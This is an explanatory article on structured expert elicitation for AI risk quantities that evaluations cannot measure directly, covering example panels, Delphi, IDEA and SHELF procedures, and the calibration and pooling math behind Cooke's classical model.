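# Structured expert elicitation for quantities that AI evaluation cannot measure directly

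## What is structured expert elicitation, and why does AI evaluation need it?

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for asking experts for numerical estimates and how uncertain they are about them. Risk analysts use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody has measured. AI evaluation, which tests what AI systems can do and what harm could follow, involves many such numbers.

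One quantity that AI evaluation cannot measure directly is the probability that a gang of cybercriminals, having already tricked its way into a large company's systems, succeeds in building and installing malware there with the help of a large language model. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked a panel of cybersecurity experts to estimate this probability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises that records how long the fastest human team took on each. The experts studied five exercises, which had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, they assumed it was the hardest the model could solve and estimated the gang's probability of success. They started from professional forecasters' estimate of 25% for a gang with no model.

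The Cybench score is not enough to answer the question, because capabilities are, as Murray and colleagues put it, "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk". The risk also depends on the gang's skill and patience and on the company's defences, none of which Cybench measures.

The target quantity is the number that a panel has to estimate, with its conditions and units stated. The estimate depends heavily on the conditions. In this case, the gang has access to the model's capabilities, by breaking its safeguards or by holding a copy of it, and may use the model however it likes. Even with these conditions stated, Murray and colleagues had to discard the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

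### What the term covers

M. Granger Morgan, an engineering and policy scholar at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a standard definition of expert elicitation in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*: seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as probability distributions. Elicitation is structured when every expert answers the same question in the same format and the organisers follow set rules for discussing and combining the answers. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed these methods for an OECD project on AI and human skills, write that a managed process reduces individual bias and the distortions that arise when people deliberate in groups. The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol are two such procedures.

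An opinion survey can look much like an elicitation, but its result describes the people who answered. If 70% of security staff say that AI helps attackers, that is a finding about security staff, and it stays true whether or not they are right. An elicitation is meant to estimate the quantity itself, so the organisers choose people for what they know and ask how unsure they are. The two methods can overlap. Baret and colleagues, for example, include the one-shot questionnaire, with its answers usually averaged, in their table of elicitation procedures.

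Elicitation overlaps with forecasting, and the same procedures serve both. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. After that period, researchers can compare at least some of the estimates with events. The practical difference is that forecasters find out about their mistakes, while members of a malware panel may never do so because no date will settle their question. Elicitation can also be about the present. Baret and colleagues remark that judging what current AI can do is "not primarily a forecasting task", since the facts already exist but are scattered through a technical literature that no single expert has read in full.

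Expert elicitation means getting numerical estimates from people, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses "elicitation" in a different sense. In AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, capability elicitation means getting a trained model to show its best performance. Testers try better prompts, give the model tools such as a command line, pick the best of several answers, or have several copies criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Both kinds of elicitation can matter in one project, because a panel that judges a model's usefulness to criminals from a carelessly run test will start from too low a score.

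### Why a number goes missing

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, sort the evidence for AI risk estimates into experiments and benchmarks, records of past incidents, and expert judgement. They drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, who had many criticisms of the first two. Benchmarks are best at showing whether a capability exists, and incident records seldom identify the tools an attacker used. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for estimates of systemic risk by "state of the art" methods but does not define them. Expert panels fill the gap, but Jackson and colleagues are uneasy about this and describe elicitation as partly "a compensatory mechanism for shortcomings in evaluation design". How far that criticism applies depends on why the measurement is missing, and there are four common reasons.

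Some experiments are possible but slow or expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability. To calculate this, METR needs to know how long each task takes a person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) counted 31 tasks in METR's suite with an estimated length of eight hours or more, of which only five have measured human times. METR pays its testers $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour, so one eight-hour attempt costs between $600 and $2,000. A failed attempt yields no usable time, and about four in ten attempts failed in the collection that supplies most of the suite. If nobody has completed a task, its author or someone familiar with it estimates the length instead. Morgan's warning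 that elicitation is not a cheap alternative to doing the science applies most to this kind of case.

**Counterfactuals.** Other quantities compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Uplift is the change in a person's performance or chance of success that comes from using an AI system, and computing it requires knowing how the person would do without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect this baseline to become harder to find as attackers build AI into their operations in ways that outsiders cannot see. They think the only remaining option may be to recruit participants and run an uplift study. Some quantities cannot be measured even with an experiment like this. One example is the memory factor, which is the time a programming task takes without a given kind of memory divided by the time it takes with it. Experimenters cannot make a programmer forget a familiar codebase.

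**Some quantities depend on people evaluators cannot test, such as criminal gangs.** Murray and colleagues' scenario requires estimates of how many gangs would attempt such an attack, how often each would try in a year, and how often each step would succeed. Volunteers can only partly stand in for the attackers, because they don't risk prison or earn a ransom. Real attackers also change tactics as defenders adapt, so an accurate estimate may be wrong within months.

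Tadepalli notes that there is no common measure of how far AI has automated AI research, and that each leading developer reports different statistics. The organisers of an expert panel therefore have to choose a scale first. Otherwise, one expert might estimate the share of tasks automated and another the share of working hours, and the average of their answers would be meaningless. The OECD project used an existing test of adult skills as its scale, and asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions.

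Some quantities have several of these problems at once. Tadepalli models whether AI progress could accelerate itself with a fixed stock of computing hardware and human researchers. One parameter, σ, measures how readily AI labour substitutes for human researchers across research tasks. Tadepalli writes, "No estimate of σ exists." To estimate it, an experimenter would have to vary the amounts of AI and human labour in a laboratory and measure the research output, which has no agreed unit.

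The parameter makes an enormous difference in one place. Let L be the output of the human researchers working alone and α the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI labour became unlimited, total output in Tadepalli's model could still not exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

If AI can do nine tenths of the tasks, the ceiling is 10 times L when σ is 0, because the tasks left to humans limit everything else. The ceiling rises to 100 times L when σ is 0.5 and to about 760,000 times L when σ is 0.83. Lacking an estimate of σ, Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an economic model by the research group Epoch AI and lets σ range from 0 to 0.83.

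A panel might do better than a borrowed number, but is unlikely to if its members are asked for σ itself. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking for quantities that an expert might observe directly. A research manager has no experience of elasticities such as σ but may have a view on how much more would get done with twice as many AI agents and the same staff. The analyst can derive σ from that answer.

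Tadepalli also calculated how much of the uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration would disappear if each input were known exactly. Knowing σ would remove 2% of it, while knowing the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance would remove 45%. Based on these figures, a panel would do better to spend its time on the second input. However, the 2% assumes that σ lies within the chosen range. If σ is 1 or above, one of the model's two conditions for acceleration holds automatically, so an expert with good reason to expect a high σ would have important information to add.

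### How to read an expert's numbers

When an expert gives the gang a 40% chance of success, the figure is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly that person expects the outcome given the evidence they have. The expert is as confident that the gang will succeed as they would be of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 40 of the 100 balls are red. Two well-informed people can hold different degrees of belief without either having made an arithmetic error. Numbers are still better than words for expressing these beliefs, because people mean very different things by a word like "likely". Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, treats purely verbal expressions of uncertainty as inadequate.

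An estimate of a quantity such as a length of time needs more than one number. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes the result of an elicitation as a probability distribution expressing what the expert knows, and a few quantiles are usually enough to sketch it. A quantile is a value below which a stated share of the person's probability lies. For example, a hypothetical expert estimating how long a programming task takes might give a 5% chance that it takes less than 4 hours, a 50% chance that it takes less than 10, and a 95% chance that it takes less than 30. Her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 4, 10 and 30 hours. The range from 4 to 30 hours is her 90% interval, since 5% of her probability lies on each side.

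Organisers can also let experts choose the bounds first and state their confidence afterwards. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. These answers can be confusing because many of the quantities in this field are themselves probabilities. Suppose an expert estimates a gang's chance of success as "30% to 60%, best guess 40%, confidence 80%". Out of 100 comparable gangs, her best guess is that 40 would succeed, and she is 80% sure that the number lies between 30 and 60.

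Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for ten quantities whose true values the organisers can look up. About nine of the intervals should contain the truth. If only five do, she is probably overconfident and her intervals are too narrow. A single miss proves nothing, and with so few questions the result depends partly on luck. A perfectly calibrated expert would capture seven or fewer of the ten about 7% of the time, but five or fewer less than 0.2% of the time. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful estimates. Someone who says that every programming task takes between one second and one century will almost never be wrong, but the range is too wide to be useful.

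An expert's own uncertainty is different from disagreement among experts, and an average can hide both. Suppose one panellist puts the gang's chance at 30%, with an interval from 25% to 35%, and a second puts it at 60%, with an interval from 55% to 65%. Both are confident, and at least one is probably wrong. On another panel, two people both say 45%, with intervals from 20% to 70%, so they agree but are both very uncertain. The mean best guess is 45% on either panel, but the next steps should differ. The first pair should compare their reasons, because one may know something the other does not. The second pair needs evidence that more discussion will not supply. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) accordingly has organisers identify the parameters on which first answers differ most and focus the discussion on those.

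Discussion can bring experts closer to agreement while making them less certain. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* found this in a study of risks to New Zealand bays. The added uncertainty may be justified, because a panellist who learns why a colleague gave a very different answer often has good reason to widen an interval.

### Origins in defence research and nuclear safety

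*We’re only in it for the knowledge* names the Delphi method as one of the first formal methods of expert elicitation. Delphi came from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, where Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early experiment with it.

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the probability of accidents that had never happened at the plants in question. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, often called the Rasmussen report after its director, Norman Rasmussen, broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined them through a logical diagram. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of this approach on a complex engineered system. Equipment records could not supply all the probabilities, so the study relied heavily on expert judgement. It documented that judgement step by step,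 which showed how widely the experts differed.

Critics then asked for principles to govern the use of such opinions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in its next major assessment, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), which covered five American power plants. Analysts convened panels of experts on particular physical questions. One panel considered six issues inside the reactor vessel and its connected pipework, including whether heat would rupture a steam generator tube (recorded in Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*). Nobody could observe the answers directly, because that would have meant melting a series of reactors. Hora and Iman (1989) set out the principles behind the panels, which included choosing experts with diverse opinions and questioning them in ways designed to counter known biases.

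None of this showed whether the experts were good at stating their uncertainty. In his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing experts on questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, and giving more weight to those who do well. This approach is now called the classical model.

AI evaluators have adopted these techniques but lack the conditions under which they were developed. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers in fields like nuclear power can specify and bound the ways a plant can fail, but nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings. A panel can answer every question on its list carefully and still miss how an accident would actually happen, because the list doesn't cover it.

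## How does a panel produce its estimates?

In most structured elicitations, experts answer alone, see how the others answered, and then answer again. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes an example about the Great Barrier Reef. In early 2016, 76 people estimated 14 quantities that monitoring agencies measured soon afterwards, including the density of a coral-eating starfish, the flow of a river and the number of days with water above 28°C. The organisers used the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi procedure whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

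### Writing a question that has an answer

For one question, participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish the Australian Institute of Marine Science would detect per two-minute "manta tow", on average, at Rib Reef in 2016. In a manta tow, a boat pulls a diver along the reef while the diver counts the starfish in view. The question specified a unit, a place, a year and a method of measurement. One participant objected that the count depends on the diver's eye and on how conspicuous the starfish are. That would be a serious problem for a census of the reef, but the participants were only estimating what the survey would record.

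Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend spelling out all these details and asking at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, to read the draft questions. Reviewers can still miss problems. The agencies that collect the reef data had reviewed the 14 questions, but participants still seem to have read two of them in different ways, and the facilitator had to clarify those two before the second round. The correct answer to a question about stranded turtles never became available because the methods of collecting the data changed during the study, so only 13 questions could be scored.

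When nobody will ever publish the answer to a question, organisers can describe a hypothetical measurement that would settle it. Murray and colleagues asked experts for the probability of "success of the malicious actor in creating malware", but this wording leaves unclear how long the actor has and whether a second attempt counts. A more precise version could read: "Suppose that 100 criminal gangs have each broken into a different large company and can use this model for 30 days. How many will get working malware onto the company's systems?" Experts who imagine this experiment are at least estimating the same thing. The wording also follows the IDEA guide's advice to ask for frequencies ("how many out of 100") where possible, because people misunderstand them less often than percentages.

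Background information can help experts understand a question, but it can also bias them through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Hemming and colleagues therefore advise organisers to hold back past data until after the first round, so that experts begin with their own reasoning and sources. Murray and colleagues couldn't do this because their panel had to start from the 25% baseline, which may have kept some answers low.

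### Choosing the experts

The reef organisers invited 305 people, found through a marine science conference, professional contacts and recommendations. Of these, 101 signed consent forms, 76 completed the first round and 58 completed the second. IDEA mainly requires that experts be able to understand the questions. The guide recommends choosing people who vary in age, background and specialism rather than seeking the most eminent.

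This advice rests largely on evidence that eminence is a poor guide to accuracy. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Participants rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do, then answered five to ten factual questions from their field. They largely agreed about who the best experts were, even in workshops where most had only just met and heard a one-minute introduction from each person. The ratings generally rose with years of experience but predicted accuracy poorly. In the final round, the correlation between reputation and accuracy ranged from 0.47, with better-regarded experts more accurate, to 0.12 in the opposite direction, and was not statistically significant in any workshop.

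Despite these results, status may still be related to accuracy. The workshops had between 13 and 25 participants, too few to detect a modest advantage reliably, and in five of the six, better-regarded experts tended to give more accurate final answers. The average correlation between reputation and accuracy, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18, which would mean that reputation accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. That is too little to justify relying on one famous person. After discussion, the group's average was about as good as the best-regarded member's answers or better in all but one workshop, where it was slightly worse.

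The reef study came to much the same conclusion. Years of experience and self-rated expertise had no important correlation with accuracy, and peers had not recommended the most accurate participants. The only clear difference was between men and women. Intervals meant to contain the truth 80% of the time did so 61% of the time for men and 81% for women, whose intervals were somewhat wider. Participants had nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts. Hemming and colleagues compared many characteristics, so another study should confirm this difference before anyone uses it to choose a panel.

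Burgman and colleagues note that experts still generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do. They add that experience improves judgement where feedback is quick and clear, as it is for weather forecasters but not for a malware panel.

The guide suggests recruiting 10 to 20 people, since earlier research found only small gains beyond 6 to 12. The reef organisers randomly divided their participants into eight groups, which had five to nine members each by the end. They also averaged the answers of all 58 people who finished, but this average was no more accurate than that of a typical small group. If people's errors were independent, averaging 58 answers instead of about seven would have cut the typical error by roughly two thirds. The participants therefore probably shared some errors, which averaging can't remove. Extra members still help cover dropouts. About a quarter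 of the reef participants left between rounds, so Hemming and colleagues recommend starting with 10 to 12 per group.

### Briefing and practice

Before the first round, the organisers explain the purpose, the timetable and the form of the questions, usually in a conference call. Many experts dislike putting numbers on things they are unsure of. The guide suggests that the organisers acknowledge this openly and explain that they need a panel because the data don't exist. It also allows experts to consult any source and talk to anyone except the other panellists during the first round.

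Practice questions let experts get used to the format, and they work best when the answers are known soon, as with weather or share prices. Practice may also reduce overconfidence. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice tested a training app in a forecasting tournament where 153 business students predicted college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more demanding training modestly reduced overconfidence. It is uncertain whether security specialists would benefit as much on questions further from everyday experience.

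### The four-step question

Each reef question had four parts. Burgman and colleagues give the wording they used in their workshops, which is close to this:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. What is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your interval contains the truth?

The word "realistically" discourages bounds that are too wide to be informative. The expert's confidence must be at least 50% because a lower figure would mean she thinks the truth is more likely to lie outside her interval than inside it, which, according to the guide, people rarely believe. She gives the bounds first so that she considers how the value could turn out very low or very high before she has a best guess to anchor on. She states her confidence last, for an interval she has chosen herself, so she doesn't have to work out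 what a 90% interval would look like.

IDEA drops the fourth step when the question is about the probability of a single event. Experts then give only a lowest, highest and best probability, so they don't have to state how likely it is that a probability is right.

Since experts choose different confidence levels, the analyst rescales their intervals to a common level before comparing them. Let L be the lowest value, U the highest, B the best guess, C the stated confidence and S the common level. The guide's formulas are:

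new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert is 60% confident that a programming task takes between 4 and 20 hours, with a best guess of 8. To convert this to an 80% interval, the distance from her best guess to each bound is multiplied by 80/60, or about 1.33, which gives 2.7 to 24 hours. This rule is rough, since the factor would be about 1.5 if her beliefs followed a bell curve. Hemming and colleagues use it because it is easy to explain and because, in their experience, fitting a curve makes little difference to the graphs. Experts who think the new interval misrepresents their beliefs can change it in the second round.

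The evidence for the four-step question is mixed and differs for each feature of the design. Asking for the two bounds separately seems to help a little. In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared people who gave one 80% interval with people who gave two separate bounds, each meant to have a 90% chance of being on the right side of the truth. Both methods ask for an 80% interval, but the people who gave separate bounds were less overconfident. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the improvement as slight.

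Letting experts state their own confidence has somewhat better support. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies with 79 health specialists and ecologists in total. Two of the studies suggested that the four-step question produces less overconfidence than a format that sets the confidence level in advance. The estimated benefit was moderate, at 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true effect could be very small. Even with the four-step question, 80% intervals contained the truth only 68% of the time.

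The evidence for putting the bounds before the best guess is weaker. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested the order in three online experiments, with 550 people in the final analysis. Half the participants gave their best guess first and half gave it last. Eight of nine comparisons of accuracy showed no significant difference. When Mandel and colleagues combined the experiments, they found a small advantage for giving the best guess last. On questions with answers between 0% and 100%, the average error was about 20 percentage points instead of 22. The order had no significant effect on the width of the intervals or on how often they contained the truth. The participants were members of the public, so experts might respond differently, but there is now little evidence that the order reduces overconfidence.

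The remaining overconfidence is similar across these studies. Intervals rescaled to 80% contained the truth between 62% and 67% of the time in Mandel and colleagues' experiments, and 69% of the time in the first round of the reef study. Without other information about a panel, a reader can therefore expect its members' 80% intervals to contain the truth about two times in three.

### Feedback, discussion and revision

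The reef participants had two weeks to send in their first estimates, with comments explaining them. The facilitator can use such comments to ask about differences between two answers. The analyst checks the estimates for slips, such as a figure in the wrong box or a percentage entered as a fraction, and raises any with the expert. Each group then receives a graph showing its members' estimates under code names and the group's average.

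One group's starfish estimates, reproduced in Hemming and colleagues' guide, show why this step matters. All but one member expected at most 0.5 starfish per tow, but the remaining answer was so high that it raised the average to 10.16. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to ask about such an outlier before deciding what to do with it. Three members revised their answers after the discussion, and the average fell to 0.32. The survey later found 0.14. The discussion reduced the error from a factor of more than 70 to little more than 2, but the new average could still have misled a reef manager. It was above 0.22 per tow, which the institute considers the start of an outbreak, while the survey result was below it.

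The reef discussion took place by email over ten days. The facilitator asked people with unusually high or low estimates to explain them and sent everyone's comments round each day. One participant corrected a mistaken estimate of 60 starfish to 0.6. Another had placed Rib Reef too close to a different town and lowered their estimate after checking.

Everyone then answered again in private. The organisers left dropouts out of the group estimates, and found that including their first-round answers would have made the estimates slightly worse. According to the guide, organisers should send the final results to the panel for approval, keep a record of every step, and publish the individual estimates beside the average.

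The reef elicitation took five weeks. Murray and colleagues gave each question 15 minutes: seven and a half for experts to read it and make a first estimate with a short rationale, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise. The shorter format makes it far easier to recruit busy people, but it leaves less time to discover misunderstandings. Murray and colleagues confirmed the two experts' misreading only after the workshop.

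### Four procedures compared

Delphi, Wideband Delphi, IDEA and SHELF all collect private estimates and let experts revise their views. The methods differ in what the experts see of one another and in whether the panel has to agree.

| Procedure | What experts see of one another | Discussion | Is agreement the aim? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Delphi | An anonymous summary of answers and reasons after each round | In writing only, through the organiser | Traditionally, yes | A summary of the last round, such as the median |
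| Wideband Delphi | An anonymous summary of estimates, and each other in meetings | Before the first estimates and after each round | Yes | An estimate the team accepts |
| IDEA | Each estimate and comment, under a code name | Once, between two private rounds | No | An average of the second estimates |
| SHELF | Each member's first private judgements | At length, with a facilitator | Yes, on what an impartial observer would believe | One probability distribution |

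Classic Delphi keeps experts apart so that a forceful or senior person cannot dominate. However, this makes it hard for them to question each other, and a misunderstanding may persist through several rounds of written summaries. Barry Boehm and John Farquhar developed Wideband Delphi in the 1970s to estimate the effort software projects would need, and added meetings so that experts could communicate more. But the experts meet before they write down any estimate, so a remark in the first meeting could anchor everyone's estimates. IDEA avoids this by forbidding panellists to discuss the questions with each other until the first round is over.

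SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private judgements and, as Mandel and colleagues note, asks for bounds before a best estimate. The group then discusses the evidence and settles on a single distribution. As O'Hagan describes it, the members agree on what a rational and impartial observer would believe after listening to them, even if their own beliefs still differ. The user receives one distribution with the reasoning behind it, without needing the formula that IDEA uses to combine answers. However, the result depends more on the facilitator and on who argued well, and disagreements are less visible than in IDEA.

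### Does discussion make estimates better or only more alike?

Harold Sackman argued in a 1974 critique of Delphi, published by RAND itself, that showing experts the group's answer pressures them to conform. If he was right, the fact that estimates narrow from round to round is not evidence that they are getting closer to the truth. Face-to-face discussion raises a similar worry, because the panellists who persuade others may not be the most reliable. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average.

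Agreement among panelists cannot by itself answer Sackman's criticism, so researchers have compared panels' estimates with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed such studies in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people who had not interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, and they warned that Delphi as used in laboratories often differs from Delphi as used in practice.

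Burgman and colleagues found that average accuracy improved after feedback and discussion in all six of their workshops. In the reef study, 44 of the 58 people who finished changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80% intervals contained the truth 77% of the time, up from 69%, a gain of one correct interval out of 13. When a group's average best guess moved, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time, yet six of the eight groups became more accurate overall. This suggests that discussion is most valuable for removing a few large mistakes, like the starfish outlier.

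Neither study shows how much of the improvement came from the discussion. The reef study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, and people can improve their estimates just by thinking again. Mandel and colleagues describe an experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig in which participants assumed that their first estimate was wrong, considered why, and made another. The average of the two was more accurate than the average of two estimates made without that instruction. Some evidence suggests that discussion adds a further benefit. The IDEA guide cites research by Anca Hanea and colleagues, connected with a US intelligence forecasting tournament, in which adding a discussion to standard Delphi improved accuracy.

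IDEA protects against conformity mainly by not requiring agreement and by keeping final answers private. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, which used the protocol with 33 participants, kept scores anonymous in both rounds for this reason. An expert can still privately adopt a colleague's number, but in the reef study Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of people following the group. The typical participant changed only three of 13 best guesses, and the researchers concluded that people were anchoring on their own first estimates. Having experts answer privately first keeps them from influencing each other's initial estimates, but it can also make them reluctant to revise their own.

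## How are separate judgements combined into one estimate?

After the last round, the organisers have several private estimates and usually need a single one. A SHELF panel agrees on one distribution through discussion, while most other procedures combine the estimates with a formula, which is called pooling. Different formulas can give very different answers from the same estimates.

### Rescaling the intervals

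Before pooling four-step answers, the analyst rescales them by S/C, the ratio of the common level to the expert's stated confidence, as described earlier. This can give odd results when S is far from C.

Suppose an expert is 50% confident that a programming task takes between 2 and 30 hours, with a best guess of 10. For a 90% interval, the multiplier is 90/50 = 1.8:

new lower bound = 10 − (10 − 2) × 1.8 = −4.4 hours

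new upper bound = 10 + (30 − 10) × 1.8 = 46 hours

Because no task takes less than zero hours, the analyst can either cut the interval off at zero, which leaves the upper bound at 46 hours, or apply the rule to the logarithms of the values, which gives about 0.6 to 72 hours. Nothing the expert said determines which upper bound to use.

The rule assumes that an interval's width grows in proportion to its confidence. That holds if the expert spreads her probability evenly on each side of her best guess, but she would then have to be certain that the task takes no more than 50 hours. If her beliefs followed a bell curve, the multiplier would be about 2.4 and there would be no upper limit. The assumption matters less when S is close to C, so analysts should choose a common level near the levels most experts stated.

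Many pooling formulas also need quantiles. In the four-step question, experts aren't asked how they divide the 10% probability outside a 90% interval, so the analyst has to assume an equal split to treat the ends of the interval as the 5% and 95% quantiles.

### Pooling with equal weights

The simplest formulas take the mean or median of the best guesses. In the reef group where one very high answer raised the mean to 10.16 starfish, the median would have been no more than 0.5. The median protects against such slips, but it also ignores how far a dissenter's answer is from the rest, even if the dissenter knows something the others do not.

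Measuring how uncertain the panel is requires combining the experts' whole distributions, which neither formula does. Suppose Ann and Ben estimate how many of 100 criminal gangs would get working malware onto a company's systems. Ann's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 5, 15 and 25 gangs, and Ben's are 40, 50 and 60.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, use these numbers to show how an analyst turns three quantiles into a full distribution. The analyst spreads 45% of the probability evenly between the 5% quantile and the median, and another 45% between the median and the 95% quantile. The last 5% on each side goes evenly between the outer quantile and the end of the range, which is 0 or 100 here. Three equal-weight rules then give these results:

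| Rule | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging quantiles | 22.5 | 32.5 | 42.5 | 20 |
| Linear pool | 5.9 | 34.8 | 59.5 | 54 |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.6 | 24.5 | 82.1 | 77 |

To average quantiles, the analyst takes the mean of the two 5% quantiles, then of the two medians, and so on. The resulting interval is as narrow as Ann's or Ben's own, so its width doesn't reflect their disagreement. Ann puts the probability of 22.5 to 42.5 gangs at about 12% and Ben puts it at about 13%, but it is 90% under the averaged quantiles.

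The linear pool is a weighted sum of the distributions. With equal weights, it averages the probabilities that Ann and Ben give to each range, so it also gives about 13% to the range from 22.5 to 42.5. Most of its probability lies in two humps, one around each expert's median. This describes the uncertainty fairly if one expert is right and nobody knows which. If each has seen half of the relevant evidence, the true value may well lie between their medians, and the linear pool is too wide.

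Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reproduce a proof of why averaging quantiles gives such narrow results. Let F⁻¹(r) be the value below which one expert's probability is r, and G⁻¹(r) the same for the other. The averaged distribution H has

H⁻¹(r) = ½ [F⁻¹(r) + G⁻¹(r)].

The slope of each of these functions is 1 divided by the probability density at that quantile. Taking slopes on both sides therefore gives

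1/h = ½ (1/f + 1/g),

where f, g and h are the densities at the r-quantile of each distribution. The new density is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities at matching quantiles. It contains nothing about how far apart those quantiles are, so disagreement cannot widen the result.

This narrowness causes errors in practice. Colson and Cooke collected 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015 in which experts had also answered questions with known answers. The averaged quantiles failed a statistical test of calibration at the 5% level in 18 of the studies, while the equal-weight linear pool failed in one. However, the IDEA protocol normally averages the experts' bounds, which amounts to averaging quantiles, and the reef groups' final intervals were still close to well calibrated. Averaging may do little harm when the members' intervals mostly overlap, but when they barely overlap, as Ann's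 and Ben's do, it hides the disagreement, which is the panel's most important finding.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities, each raised to the power of the expert's weight, and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. One advantage is that the result is the same whether the experts take account of new evidence before or after pooling. However, if any expert gives an outcome zero probability, the pool does too.

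The logarithmic pool usually favours values that all the experts find plausible. Ann and Ben agree on almost no plausible values, so the result depends on the tails of their distributions, which the analyst filled in. If their distributions were bell curves, the logarithmic pool's 90% interval would be 20 gangs wide instead of 77, while the linear pool's would hardly change. The logarithmic pool is therefore a poor choice when experts disagree sharply and have each stated only three quantiles.

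The choice also matters for the probability of a single event. If one expert says 1% and another 20%, the linear pool gives 10.5% and the logarithmic pool 4.8%. An organisation that acts when a risk exceeds 5% would act on the linear result but not the logarithmic one.

### The classical model

Equal weights treat Ann and Ben as equally good at stating their uncertainty. In the classical model, organisers test this with seed questions, whose answers they can check. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score on these questions was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

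Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. Each expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% quantile for every seed question. These divide the possible values into four bins, and if the expert is well calibrated, the true answers fall into the bins with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst counts how many of the n true answers fell into each bin and divides by n to get the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The relative information measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

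I(s,p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

It is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will rarely match p exactly, so the analyst needs to know how large a mismatch chance could produce. If such an expert answers many independent questions, 2nI approximately follows a chi-square distribution. The distribution has three degrees of freedom because the four shares add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as that expert's 2nI.

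Suppose that Ann answers ten seed questions and the true answers fall into her bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. Then

I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.044,

so 2nI is about 0.89 and her calibration score is about 0.83. That is the highest possible score with ten questions, because nobody can have half an answer in an outer bin. If the counts had been 4, 1, 1 and 4, I would be about 1.36, 2nI about 27.3, and the score about 0.000005. The score falls very quickly as answers move into the outer bins:

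| Answers in each bin | Answers outside the 90% interval | 2nI | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
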